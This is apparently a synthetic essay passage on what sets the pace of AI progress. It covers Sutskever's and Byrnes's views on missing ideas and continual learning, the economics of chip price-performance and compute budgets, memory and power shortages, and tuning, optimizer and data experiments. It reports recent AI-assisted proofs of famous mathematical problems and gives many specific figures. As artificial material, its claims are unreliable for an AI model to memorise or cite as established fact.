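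A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in roughly 110 million words by age fifteen. The small model in the earlier Chinchilla example, with 3 billion parameters, trained on 180 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as many.

Sutskever compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, and most people would expect the second to have the better career. He suspects that companies make models even more like the first student when they design training tasks to resemble the tests used to judge the models. One of his examples from 2025, a model that fixes one bug by reintroducing another, quickly became outdated. By late 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

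Sutskever also discusses an inefficiency in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores. In the simplest version, the model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and the training program uses that one score to adjust all of them. A value function would estimate along the way how well the attempt is going, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever expects value functions to save a lot of compute, but they are not the missing idea he has in mind, because he says that anything they make possible is also possible without them, only more slowly.

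Patel raised the possibility that the comparison with a teenager is unfair because evolution may have given people a large head start. Sutskever agreed that it might have given them an edge, for example through emotions that help them make decisions. But evolution can't have prepared anyone for programming, and Byrnes makes a similar point about science and rockets. The remaining explanation is a general ability to learn, which nobody has yet reproduced.

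The other limit is the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so what it picks up during a job goes into its context, the text it can draw on at that moment. A context can hold only so much, and finding the right detail among millions of tokens is hard. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* contrasts this with learning that changes the parameters, which no frontier model could do when the essay appeared. The essay suggests that a model working from its context mostly recombines ideas it already has, while changing the parameters might let it form new ones.

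Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that no model can acquire the ability to learn continually by imitating people. A network trained to imitate can only make predictions that its fixed parameters can express. Somebody who studies a new subject for months may end up with ideas far outside the range they started with, and Byrnes thinks a longer context won't let the model do the same. In a system that kept learning, the learning would come from a surrounding program that gathered new data and continued training the network.

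This does not rule out building such a program around a language model. Byrnes treats that as a separate question, though he doubts it would work. If it did, continual learning would be an addition to the current paradigm.

Others think ordinary improvements may be enough. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written notes, better memory and longer contexts will make models quite good at continual learning over 2026 and 2027. The essay compares how two models handle an irrelevant note about an apple at the start of their context. Claude ignores it, while Kimi K2.5 always brings it up. If newer models keep getting better at judging which notes matter, a model with good notes might do many jobs well without changing its parameters, though notes help less with skills that people can't easily write down.

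*Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a disagreement within the industry about how hard continual learning is to solve. In June 2025 Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Sutskever later agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

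In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel says that such gaps in models' abilities keep them from being valuable across the economy, and he rejects the explanation that companies are merely slow to adopt new technology. But both can easily be true, so we can't tell from weak sales outside programming which matters more.

### The test from mathematics

In one example from his 2025 essay, Byrnes compared finding the core of intelligence to proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to explain why nobody had found that core despite the rewards. Nobody had proved the hypothesis when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He suggested that perhaps the proof was simply hard to find, and that it might look elegant once somebody found it.

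On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

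The proof supports Byrnes in one respect, because a solution existed that people had failed to find for 167 years. But a language model helped find it, and Byrnes considers language models the wrong class of algorithm. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". On December 2, Anthropic posted a paper in which an internal model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes that result and the computer checks that a formal version passed. Byrnes had expected language models to help find the next paradigm only in the way that Google and software libraries help researchers,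 a comparison that now understates their contribution, at least in mathematics.

If models can find ideas that mathematicians missed for generations, they may also shorten the wait for a missing idea in AI. However, a computer can check a proof line by line, while researchers have to test a new learning algorithm in training runs, and results from a small run may not hold in a large one.

The proofs also weaken one reading of Sutskever's comparison with the over-practised student. Nobody could have drilled a model on known proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, so it must have applied what it had learned to something new. But the proofs are little evidence of sample efficiency, because they would be just as valid even if Claude trained on far more text than any mathematician could read in a lifetime. They don't show continual learning either, because a model can keep its intermediate results in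 its context, finish the proof, and start the next problem with the same parameters.

No model has yet passed Byrnes's own test either, which is to build a large company without human help. That would require a model to act for years on slow and ambiguous feedback, whereas a proof checker gives quick and clear feedback. LeCun's claim is about the physical world, which these proofs don't involve.

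It is also unclear how much the transformer contributed to the proofs. Amodei wrote in 2025 that all models at the time used a modified version of the basic transformer, a passage Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The proofs came later, and the models behind them may have departed further from that design. Even if they didn't, Jones and Altman could both still be right, since a transformer that proves famous conjectures may be far less efficient than a design nobody has found yet.

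## The case that cheaper chips and larger budgets set the pace

People who think hardware sets the pace argue that the price of computation and how much anyone will spend on it limit AI progress. They rarely claim that ideas are worthless, but they think researchers find good ideas, or discover that old ones work, once they can afford enough computation to try them.

### From raw power to the big blob of compute

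Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford, made an early version of this argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He blamed AI's disappointing progress on computers that were about a million times too slow. He estimated that human vision applies a simple operation, such as a filter, to a million-pixel picture 10,000 times a second. The PDP-10, a common research computer, took 160 seconds to do this once, which made it 1.6 million times slower. He compared AI to flight. Birds showed that flight was possible, but it was "heartbreakingly difficult" without a powerful engine, while "with enough power anything will fly". He thought it was best to get a bad aeroplane into the air and refine its aerodynamics afterwards.

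*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), unsigned notes from the computer directory of the Stanford AI pioneer John McCarthy, reply that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more computing power. They add that, by Moravec's own arithmetic, if speed were the only obstacle, a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able to demonstrate a brute-force solution.

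The objection is a good one, because nobody knew what program to run for those two days. But Moravec also argued that faster machines would let researchers compare methods by experiment. Slow machines also ruled out learning from large numbers of examples. At two days per picture, a single pass through the 1.2 million images used to train AlexNet in 2012 would have taken more than 6,000 years.

Moravec wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI tends to improve at the same pace as researchers get access to faster hardware. Sutton explains why researchers keep underestimating this effect. They work as if the computation available to them were fixed, so they try to improve their programs by building in human knowledge of the problem. This helps only at first, and as computation gets cheaper, a general method that can use much more of it overtakes their programs.

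His examples include chess, where massive search on special hardware beat the world champion in 1997, and Go, which followed about 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

Sutton recommends methods that keep improving as computation grows, and somebody has to find them. The modern vision networks he praises keep one built-in idea, convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image. Gwern could accept all of Sutton's essay and still say that language models needed attention before they could make good use of cheap computation.

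Dario Amodei set out a similar view in 2017, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He restated it in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei says that clever new techniques don't matter very much and that only a few things do. He recalls listing seven:

- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
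- how long the model trains
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or earning a score in reinforcement learning
- normalization and conditioning, which he counts as two factors and which keep the numbers in a network stable during training

Of the seven factors Amodei lists, a company can simply buy more of only two, compute and training time. The other five involve data, research or engineering. In Amodei's own example, which is about data, the first GPT model was trained on fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction did not carry over well to other tasks. Models started to generalize when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web.

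The list omits architecture, although one item on it, normalization, is part of the transformer's design. Amodei says he has seen little that contradicts his hypothesis, and that reinforcement learning now shows the same steady gains from longer training as text prediction did. He admits that models need far more text than people do, but guesses that this won't matter. Sutton seems to disagree. Patel, who has interviewed both men, describes Sutton as sceptical of language models. In Patel's paraphrase, Sutton objects that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and compute.

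### Old methods that began to work

The best evidence for the hardware view comes from old methods that succeeded once people ran them on new chips. Backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each parameter in a network, became popular in 1986. For the next two decades, researchers had trouble training networks with many layers, and by the late 2000s many of them trained each layer separately before training the whole network.

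*Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireșan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) left that preparation out. The team trained ordinary feed-forward networks with plain backpropagation, on a graphics card that ran the main calculations up to 40 times faster than a conventional processor. Their best network had 12 million parameters and misclassified only 0.35% of the digits in a standard test, a record at the time. Training took almost five days. At a fortieth of the speed it would have taken about six months, and few researchers would wait that long to find out whether a supposedly outdated method worked. The team also repeatedly distorted the training images so that the network rarely trained on the same one twice, but others had done this before.

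Two years later Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a network now called AlexNet in a competition to recognize objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design that researchers had trained with backpropagation since the late 1980s. It had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards sold for video games. Its designers expected better results simply from faster cards and larger datasets.

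The case that hardware was the main thing missing is weaker for AlexNet than for the digit networks, because AlexNet also needed a labelled set of 1.2 million photographs that had not existed a few years earlier. The team also used a simpler activation function that sped up training, a recent technique called dropout that discouraged memorization, and its own fast code for the graphics cards. Cheap hardware helps explain why a network like this won around 2012 and not in 1995, but it doesn't explain why this team won, since its rivals could have bought the same cards.

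### How fast computation gets cheaper

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years. Chips have become more expensive, but their speed has risen much faster. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys about 37 times the performance. That growth also averages 49% a year over the nine years to 2025.

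The 49% figure is based on the average performance that buyers got per dollar, not on the best chip on sale. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of the AI chips sold by their total cost, so chips that sell widely count for more. The average jumps when buyers switch to a new generation. It grew by only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over.

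Performance is harder to define than price, because a chip can trade precision for speed. It can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the operations it can do per second. Epoch AI therefore multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. A chip that does 1,000 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 2,000 on 8-bit numbers scores 16,000 either way.

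Older estimates are lower, partly because they measured different things. Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years, or grew 33% a year, across 470 graphics cards released between 2006 and 2021. That study measured 32-bit speed, counted each model once regardless of sales, and included many cards that nobody used for AI. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) covers only AI chips but still uses 32-bit speed, and notes that real performance may be higher because developers now train at lower precision. Another Epoch AI comparison includes a share of the surrounding server's cost in each chip's price.

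Lower precision gave developers a further gain on top of the 49%, but they have already made most of that gain. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and have little or no room to shrink further. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which give roughly an eightfold speedup.

Profit margins also affect the figures. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 2.5 times as much performance in Google's TPU v6e as in Nvidia's GB300. Google designs its own chips, so Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large profit. A company can therefore get cheaper computation by cutting out a supplier's margin, even if chip technology doesn't improve.

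All these figures use peak speeds from specification sheets. Actual performance also depends on memory and the connections between chips, which can improve at a different rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Cheaper chips or more money

Training compute for the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year, far faster than price-performance. The rest must come from somewhere else:

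5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4

This factor of 3.4 covers larger budgets, longer training runs and better use of each chip. Higher spending explains nearly all of it, since Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year. Longer runs are themselves largely a matter of budget, because the extra chip time costs money.

Because the factors multiply, logarithms are a fair way to divide the growth among them. The logarithm of 1.49 is about 25% of the logarithm of 5, so cheaper chips account for about a quarter of the growth and the other factors for the rest. Across Epoch AI's interval for price-performance, the share from cheaper chips ranges from 19% to 31%.

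Two other calculations give nearly the same answer. In one, Epoch AI splits the growth of large training runs since 2018 into faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer runs (1.53-fold). The other uses sales of all the AI chips that Epoch AI has priced. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending on these chips rose about 16-fold after inflation, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion, while their performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold.

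| What grew | Period | Contribution of better or cheaper chips | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in frontier training runs | since 2020 | 1.49-fold a year | 25% |
| Compute in large training runs, by physical inputs | since 2018 | 1.41-fold a year | 27% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2023 to 2025 | 2.5-fold in total | 25% |

The close agreement is partly luck. The first and third rows use the same price data, and the second measures chip speed rather than price. The first row also applies a rate measured since 2023 to growth since 2020. It assumes that a laboratory's costs follow the price of newly sold chips, although those costs also depend on staff, electricity and older hardware.

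Number precision could change the result more. Training compute is a count of operations, regardless of how many bits each one uses, while the 49% excludes any gain from switching to shorter numbers. If developers halved the length of their numbers over three years, for example, the operations they got per dollar would grow about 1.9-fold a year and the hardware share would rise to 39%, still less than half.

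If only price-performance kept improving, while budgets, run lengths and the use of each chip stayed the same, a tenfold increase in training compute would take almost six years, compared with about 17 months at the recent pace. On the scaling curve fitted to small transformers, halving the gap between a model's loss and the floor would take nearly 19 years instead of four to five. Sutton's essay attributes the success of general methods ultimately to falling costs, but since 2020 costs have fallen too slowly to explain most of the growth in compute.

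Cheaper chips probably helped attract the investment that now contributes more to growth than they do, so they may matter more than a quarter as much as budgets. At 2016 price-performance, the hardware for a modern training run would cost about 37 times as much, and companies might never have started spending on this scale.

Budgets also depend on methods. The calculation shows which inputs grew, but not why companies paid for them. Sutskever says they did so because scale reliably gave better models. If so, someone who thinks architecture limits progress could accept the split and still argue that the transformer made the spending worthwhile.

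Longer training runs will probably stop contributing before the other sources do. A run uses the methods, and mostly the chips, available when it begins, so a developer who starts later can take advantage of better ones. Suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date, and that chips and methods together improve at a continuous annual rate g. A run of T years then provides useful computation in proportion to

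T · e^(−gT)

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI uses annual gains of 1.35-fold for hardware and 3-fold for algorithms. These give g ≈ 1.4 and a best length of 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's own estimate. Run lengths have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and should reach that limit around 2027, although the 90% interval runs from 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

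### The falling price of a given score

Using a trained model also costs money, and methods seem to have contributed more than hardware to lowering that cost. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated how the price of reaching a given test score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied prices from archived lists by the amount of text each model processed and wrote during the test. For difficult science questions and competition mathematics, the price of a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year.

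Some of this fall could reflect smaller profits. To separate that effect, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and offer as a service. Competition should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of running them. They treated the fall in open-weight prices as technical progress and attributed any faster fall in other models' prices to growing competition. They then divided the open-weight figure by the improvement in hardware and attributed the result to algorithms.

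| Annual fall in price for a given score | Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Part due to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Part due to cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Part due to algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The competition row here is the figure for all models divided by the figure for open-weight models. The study assumes that hardware costs fall by 30% a year. With Epoch AI's newer price-performance figure, the part due to algorithms would still be about 3.1-fold.

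"Algorithms" here means everything except hardware and competition. It includes better training data and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. It also includes distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Distillation requires a larger model that somebody has already paid to train, so part of this gain depends on earlier spending.

The estimate is also uncertain, with a 90% interval for the algorithmic part of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold on science questions. It covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have produced. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this is because developers optimize many models for other goals, such as speed.

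Better methods quickly made existing abilities cheaper, but new records often still took more money. The cost of running the top model on these tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the newest models were larger and wrote more intermediate reasoning. Among the best-value models, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast once the team held price constant. Holding price constant made much less difference in mathematics and programming.

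### When money can't buy enough chips

Larger budgets speed up AI progress only if companies can use them to get more computing power. In 2024 and 2025 the most common obstacle to expansion was electricity for data centers, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. By May 2026 it was the supply of chips. Five large technology companies planned almost $700 billion of capital spending that year, but a new factory for advanced chips takes two to four years to build. Chip and memory makers had invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because they had lost money by overbuilding after the pandemic. AI companies are therefore competing for the output of factories planned years ago, when manufacturers were cautious, and in the short run much of their extra money goes into higher prices.

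The shortage has already raised the cost of older chips. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported in 2026 that the rental price of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, had risen by around 30% since November. Normally the price would fall as better chips appeared. Epoch AI's price-performance series ends in 2025, so it doesn't show whether computation kept getting cheaper through the shortage.

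The supply of memory is especially hard to expand. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking memory chips, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. Each gigabyte takes three to four times as many silicon wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and over 90% of the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. AI companies could still outbid phone makers for processor capacity, but they were already using nearly all the memory and packaging.

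By 2026 the packaging shortage had eased a little, but the factory lines for the newest processors were full and memory remained scarce. Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, cites industry sources who think the price of high-bandwidth memory could more than double in 2027. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and doubts that supply will catch up before late 2028.

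Earlier warnings about memory are a reason not to treat such limits as permanent. Constantin's 2023 essay *The Transistor Cliff* considered a case in which slow memory would limit growth in training compute to threefold at most by 2030. At the recent rate, training compute grows that much in about eight months. Constantin also described ways around the limit, including stacked memory and programs that fetch data less often. Engineers adopted both, and developers now want more stacked memory than they can get.

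Electricity could become the tightest limit again. Computation per watt improves by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI, close to the rate for computation per dollar. A dollar's worth of chips therefore needs about as much power as before, and electricity demand rises almost in step with chip spending. Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years, but it also needs a grid connection. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency listed grid connection delays among the limits on growth, Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support.

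The computing power needed for the largest training runs is also growing faster than the supply of AI chips. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Even after allowing for longer runs, the clusters that train frontier models need about 3.6 times as much computing power each year as the year before. They can keep growing at that rate only by using an ever larger share of the world's chips, which leaves a smaller share to run existing models for paying customers.

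Memory shortages have often ended in gluts, because companies start building factories when prices are high and finish them after demand has weakened. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, says there is a risk of overcapacity this time too. A glut would make memory chips cheaper for AI developers, but if falling AI investment caused it, developers might not have the money to buy more.

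## The case that engineering practice and culture set the pace

Two laboratories can buy the same chips, copy the same published design and still produce models of very different quality. People who think engineering sets the pace attribute the difference to how well each laboratory does the work between choosing a design and finishing a model. Researchers can measure much of this engineering practice by changing one thing at a time and comparing results. Culture consists of the habits and institutions that determine how well an organisation does this work and what it chooses to scale. It is harder to study because outsiders have to infer it from what companies release and what insiders later say.

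### What the work consists of

Engineers have to choose many settings that the architecture doesn't specify. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how much each training update changes the parameters. If it is too low, training wastes compute, and if it is too high, the run can fail. The best value often changes as models grow, and training a frontier model repeatedly to find it would be too expensive, so engineers tune small models and extrapolate.

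Data curation also relies on small trials. Engineers extract text from web pages, remove duplicates, filter out what they think is useless, and train small models on the result to see whether they were right. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models on 25 corpora and measured how accurately the small models predicted which corpora would work best at the largest scale tested.

Other engineers write the low-level code that moves numbers inside a chip, or keep a training run stable for weeks on thousands of machines. All of them need reliable measurements, because two runs of the same recipe differ slightly by chance, and a new method can look good only because nobody tuned the old one. Shared code and public benchmarks help others catch such mistakes.

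### When the old design catches up

In 2017, the LSTM was still the leading design for language. Researchers had published several supposedly better recurrent networks, but had tested each with its own code and its own amount of tuning. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM, in the same way, with the recurrent highway network, which can process each word in several steps, and with a design that a search program had picked from thousands of candidates. An automatic tuner chose the settings for each design, and needed about 1,500 trial runs for a single four-layer LSTM.

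They measured perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a small corpus. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Design | Earlier published result at a similar size | After equal tuning, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

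The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues considered a gap of 1.0 reliable, so its lead over the design found by search was real but small. Merity and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), where a plain LSTM beat more complicated rivals.

The LSTM's low score also depended on two recent techniques, a new form of dropout and shared word representations for input and output. Without either one, its perplexity rose to between 63 and 65. But the earlier LSTM in the table already used both, so they don't explain the improvement. Melis and colleagues put it down to careful tuning and careful choices about the model's details.

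The three designs were also closely related. The transformer came out a month before this experiment, and tuning did not keep the LSTM in the lead for long after that. Equal tuning can show that several similar designs are about equally good, but that doesn't mean every design is.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Fedus and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 proposed modifications to the transformer in one codebase and compared each with a baseline of 223 million parameters. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Those that did were usually minor changes, made the model larger or slower, or had originated in the same codebase. To check for mistakes, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review its code, and the six who replied all approved it.

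This experiment shows that few ideas still work in somebody else's code. It is weaker evidence about tuning, because Narang and colleagues deliberately kept the settings fixed. They made an exception for the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. After 25 tuning attempts, its loss had fallen from 2.40 to 2.27, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.18.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*. They trained 19 modified transformers and a baseline, each with 1.2 billion parameters, and ran the baseline three times to see how much its average score on 12 benchmarks varied by chance. After a statistical correction for testing many ideas at once, only two modifications clearly helped. One of those broke down at 3 billion parameters in all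 three attempts.

The result is better than the title suggests. All seven of the promising modifications that completed training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. They were all compared with a single baseline run, so an unlucky run would have inflated every gain, but the gains are several times the chance variation at 1.2 billion parameters. The modification that did best at 3 billion had been statistically indistinguishable from the baseline at 1.2 billion, so a strict test at one size can reject ideas that work.

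Zhao and colleagues also found that laboratories that judge designs by loss can miss large drops in benchmark accuracy. When they replaced softmax with a function that scores each position separately, loss rose by only 2.4%, but benchmark accuracy fell by 16 percentage points.

Some of the changes that helped in Narang's tests, including a better activation function and a simpler form of normalization, are now standard and are in the Tencent baseline. So the field does adopt architectural improvements, but it finds them by testing many ideas that fail.

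### Optimizers and the missing speedups

An optimizer is the rule that turns a measured error into a correction to the parameters. AdamW has been the usual choice for years, although researchers keep claiming that rivals train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues tested ten of these rivals on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). They tuned each optimizer one setting at a time, keeping any change that clearly lowered the loss, until no change helped.

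Many of the earlier papers had compared their optimizers with AdamW at settings borrowed from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a speedup as large as most of those the papers claimed. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only 1.1 times as fast. Wen and colleagues' fitted curves predicted that Muon, one of the strongest rivals, would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion.

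Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that new optimizers' gains over AdamW had shrunk in larger models because researchers had chosen poor settings for those models. They worked out how the learning rate and other settings should change as a network gets wider and deeper. Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters under these rules, but soon lost that advantage under incorrect ones.

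Small mistakes matter this much because loss falls so slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to C^(−b), then for small changes

ΔC / C ≈ (1 / b) · ΔL / L

Qiu and colleagues cite estimates as low as 0.05 for b, the exponent relating loss to compute. At that value, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute, so a slightly wrong learning rate can hide a real improvement or create a false one.

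Wen, who led the first study, has since found another way to recover the gains. Training normally uses weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) instead held the overall size of each block of parameters constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's advantage over AdamW rose from about 10% to between 20% and 30%, and it grew with longer training. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon also reached lower loss than AdamW on a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. Muon stayed stable when each correction drew on two or three times as much text, which lets more chips work in parallel.

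An optimizer's speed depends on how well it is implemented. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small models and found that Muon won every comparison at equal amounts of data. At equal training time, AdamW won on language, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the time. The first Wen study notes that a good implementation can cut the extra work per step to less than 10%. Picking settings at random also hurt Muon more than AdamW, so a laboratory that tunes carelessly might be better off with AdamW.

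None of these gains is very large by itself. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a 1.4-fold speedup equals about two and a half months of that growth, and a twofold speedup about five months. Leading laboratories probably already use a better baseline than the one in the optimizer papers, so that twofold gain isn't available to them. But independent gains multiply, and a laboratory that measures badly may miss real improvements and adopt changes that don't help.

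### Better data or better recipes?

Forecasters often call any AI improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that this makes people think of clever new methods, when most of the improvement has come from better training data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which by his account has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2, released two years earlier, but is far more capable. He thinks the main reason is its training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks people test.

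Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores across generations. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge numbers of synthetic math and programming problems. Laboratories also pay experts to write examples, and he puts the annual revenue of two companies that supply such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, at about $1 billion each. He admits that his case is "theoretically just vibes" and suggests testing it by training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute, to see which change helps more. He would bet that the new data does.

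Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author named Han published an experiment of this kind on Patel's blog in September 2026. They took one published training recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2, and included changes to the optimizer, normalization, initialization and the way the network represents word order. The corpora ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection whose makers trained a program to pick out text likely to improve a model.

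Patel and Han trained combinations of these at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination and budget, they tried several model sizes and used the one with the lowest loss on held-out text. They couldn't compare loss across corpora, because some text is easier to predict, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain.

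At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus gave a 12.0-fold gain, and changing the recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Data accounts for about two-thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale, so Millidge would have won his bet, at least at this amount of compute.

Patel and Han then scored all 49 pairs of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A model that adds an effect for the recipe to an effect for the corpus explains 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% includes chance, since they trained each pair only once. The best recipe therefore doesn't seem to depend much on the corpus.

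The compute figures fit that picture less well. If the two gains were fully independent, they would multiply to 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44-fold. But changing both at once gave only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. One possible reason is that better data lets a much smaller run reach the old score, and some recipe improvements do little in small runs.

This would fit a warning from Patel and Han themselves, who think recipe work contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable at all. As models, texts and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. A recipe that prevents these problems may show almost no benefit in a run that would not have had them anyway. Every run in the experiment used less than half the compute of the larger 2017 transformer, and Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much as the largest run.

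Data quality may also matter less in large models. Useless text takes up some of a small model's limited capacity, whereas a large model has capacity to spare. Strict filtering leaves less text, so a frontier developer would have to repeat it dozens of times, which Patel and Han say works worse than using more text of lower average quality.

The experiment has other limits. Patel and Han carefully tuned only the learning rate, so the older recipes might do better if experts tuned them. One corpus, the Pile, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because its legal opinions, patents and computer code don't help with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A programming benchmark might have reversed that result. All the recipes use transformers, so the 3.7-fold gain excludes any gain from the switch from LSTMs. Most of the corpora are selections from the same web archive, so the experiment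 tests curation but not the synthetic problems and expert examples that Millidge emphasizes.

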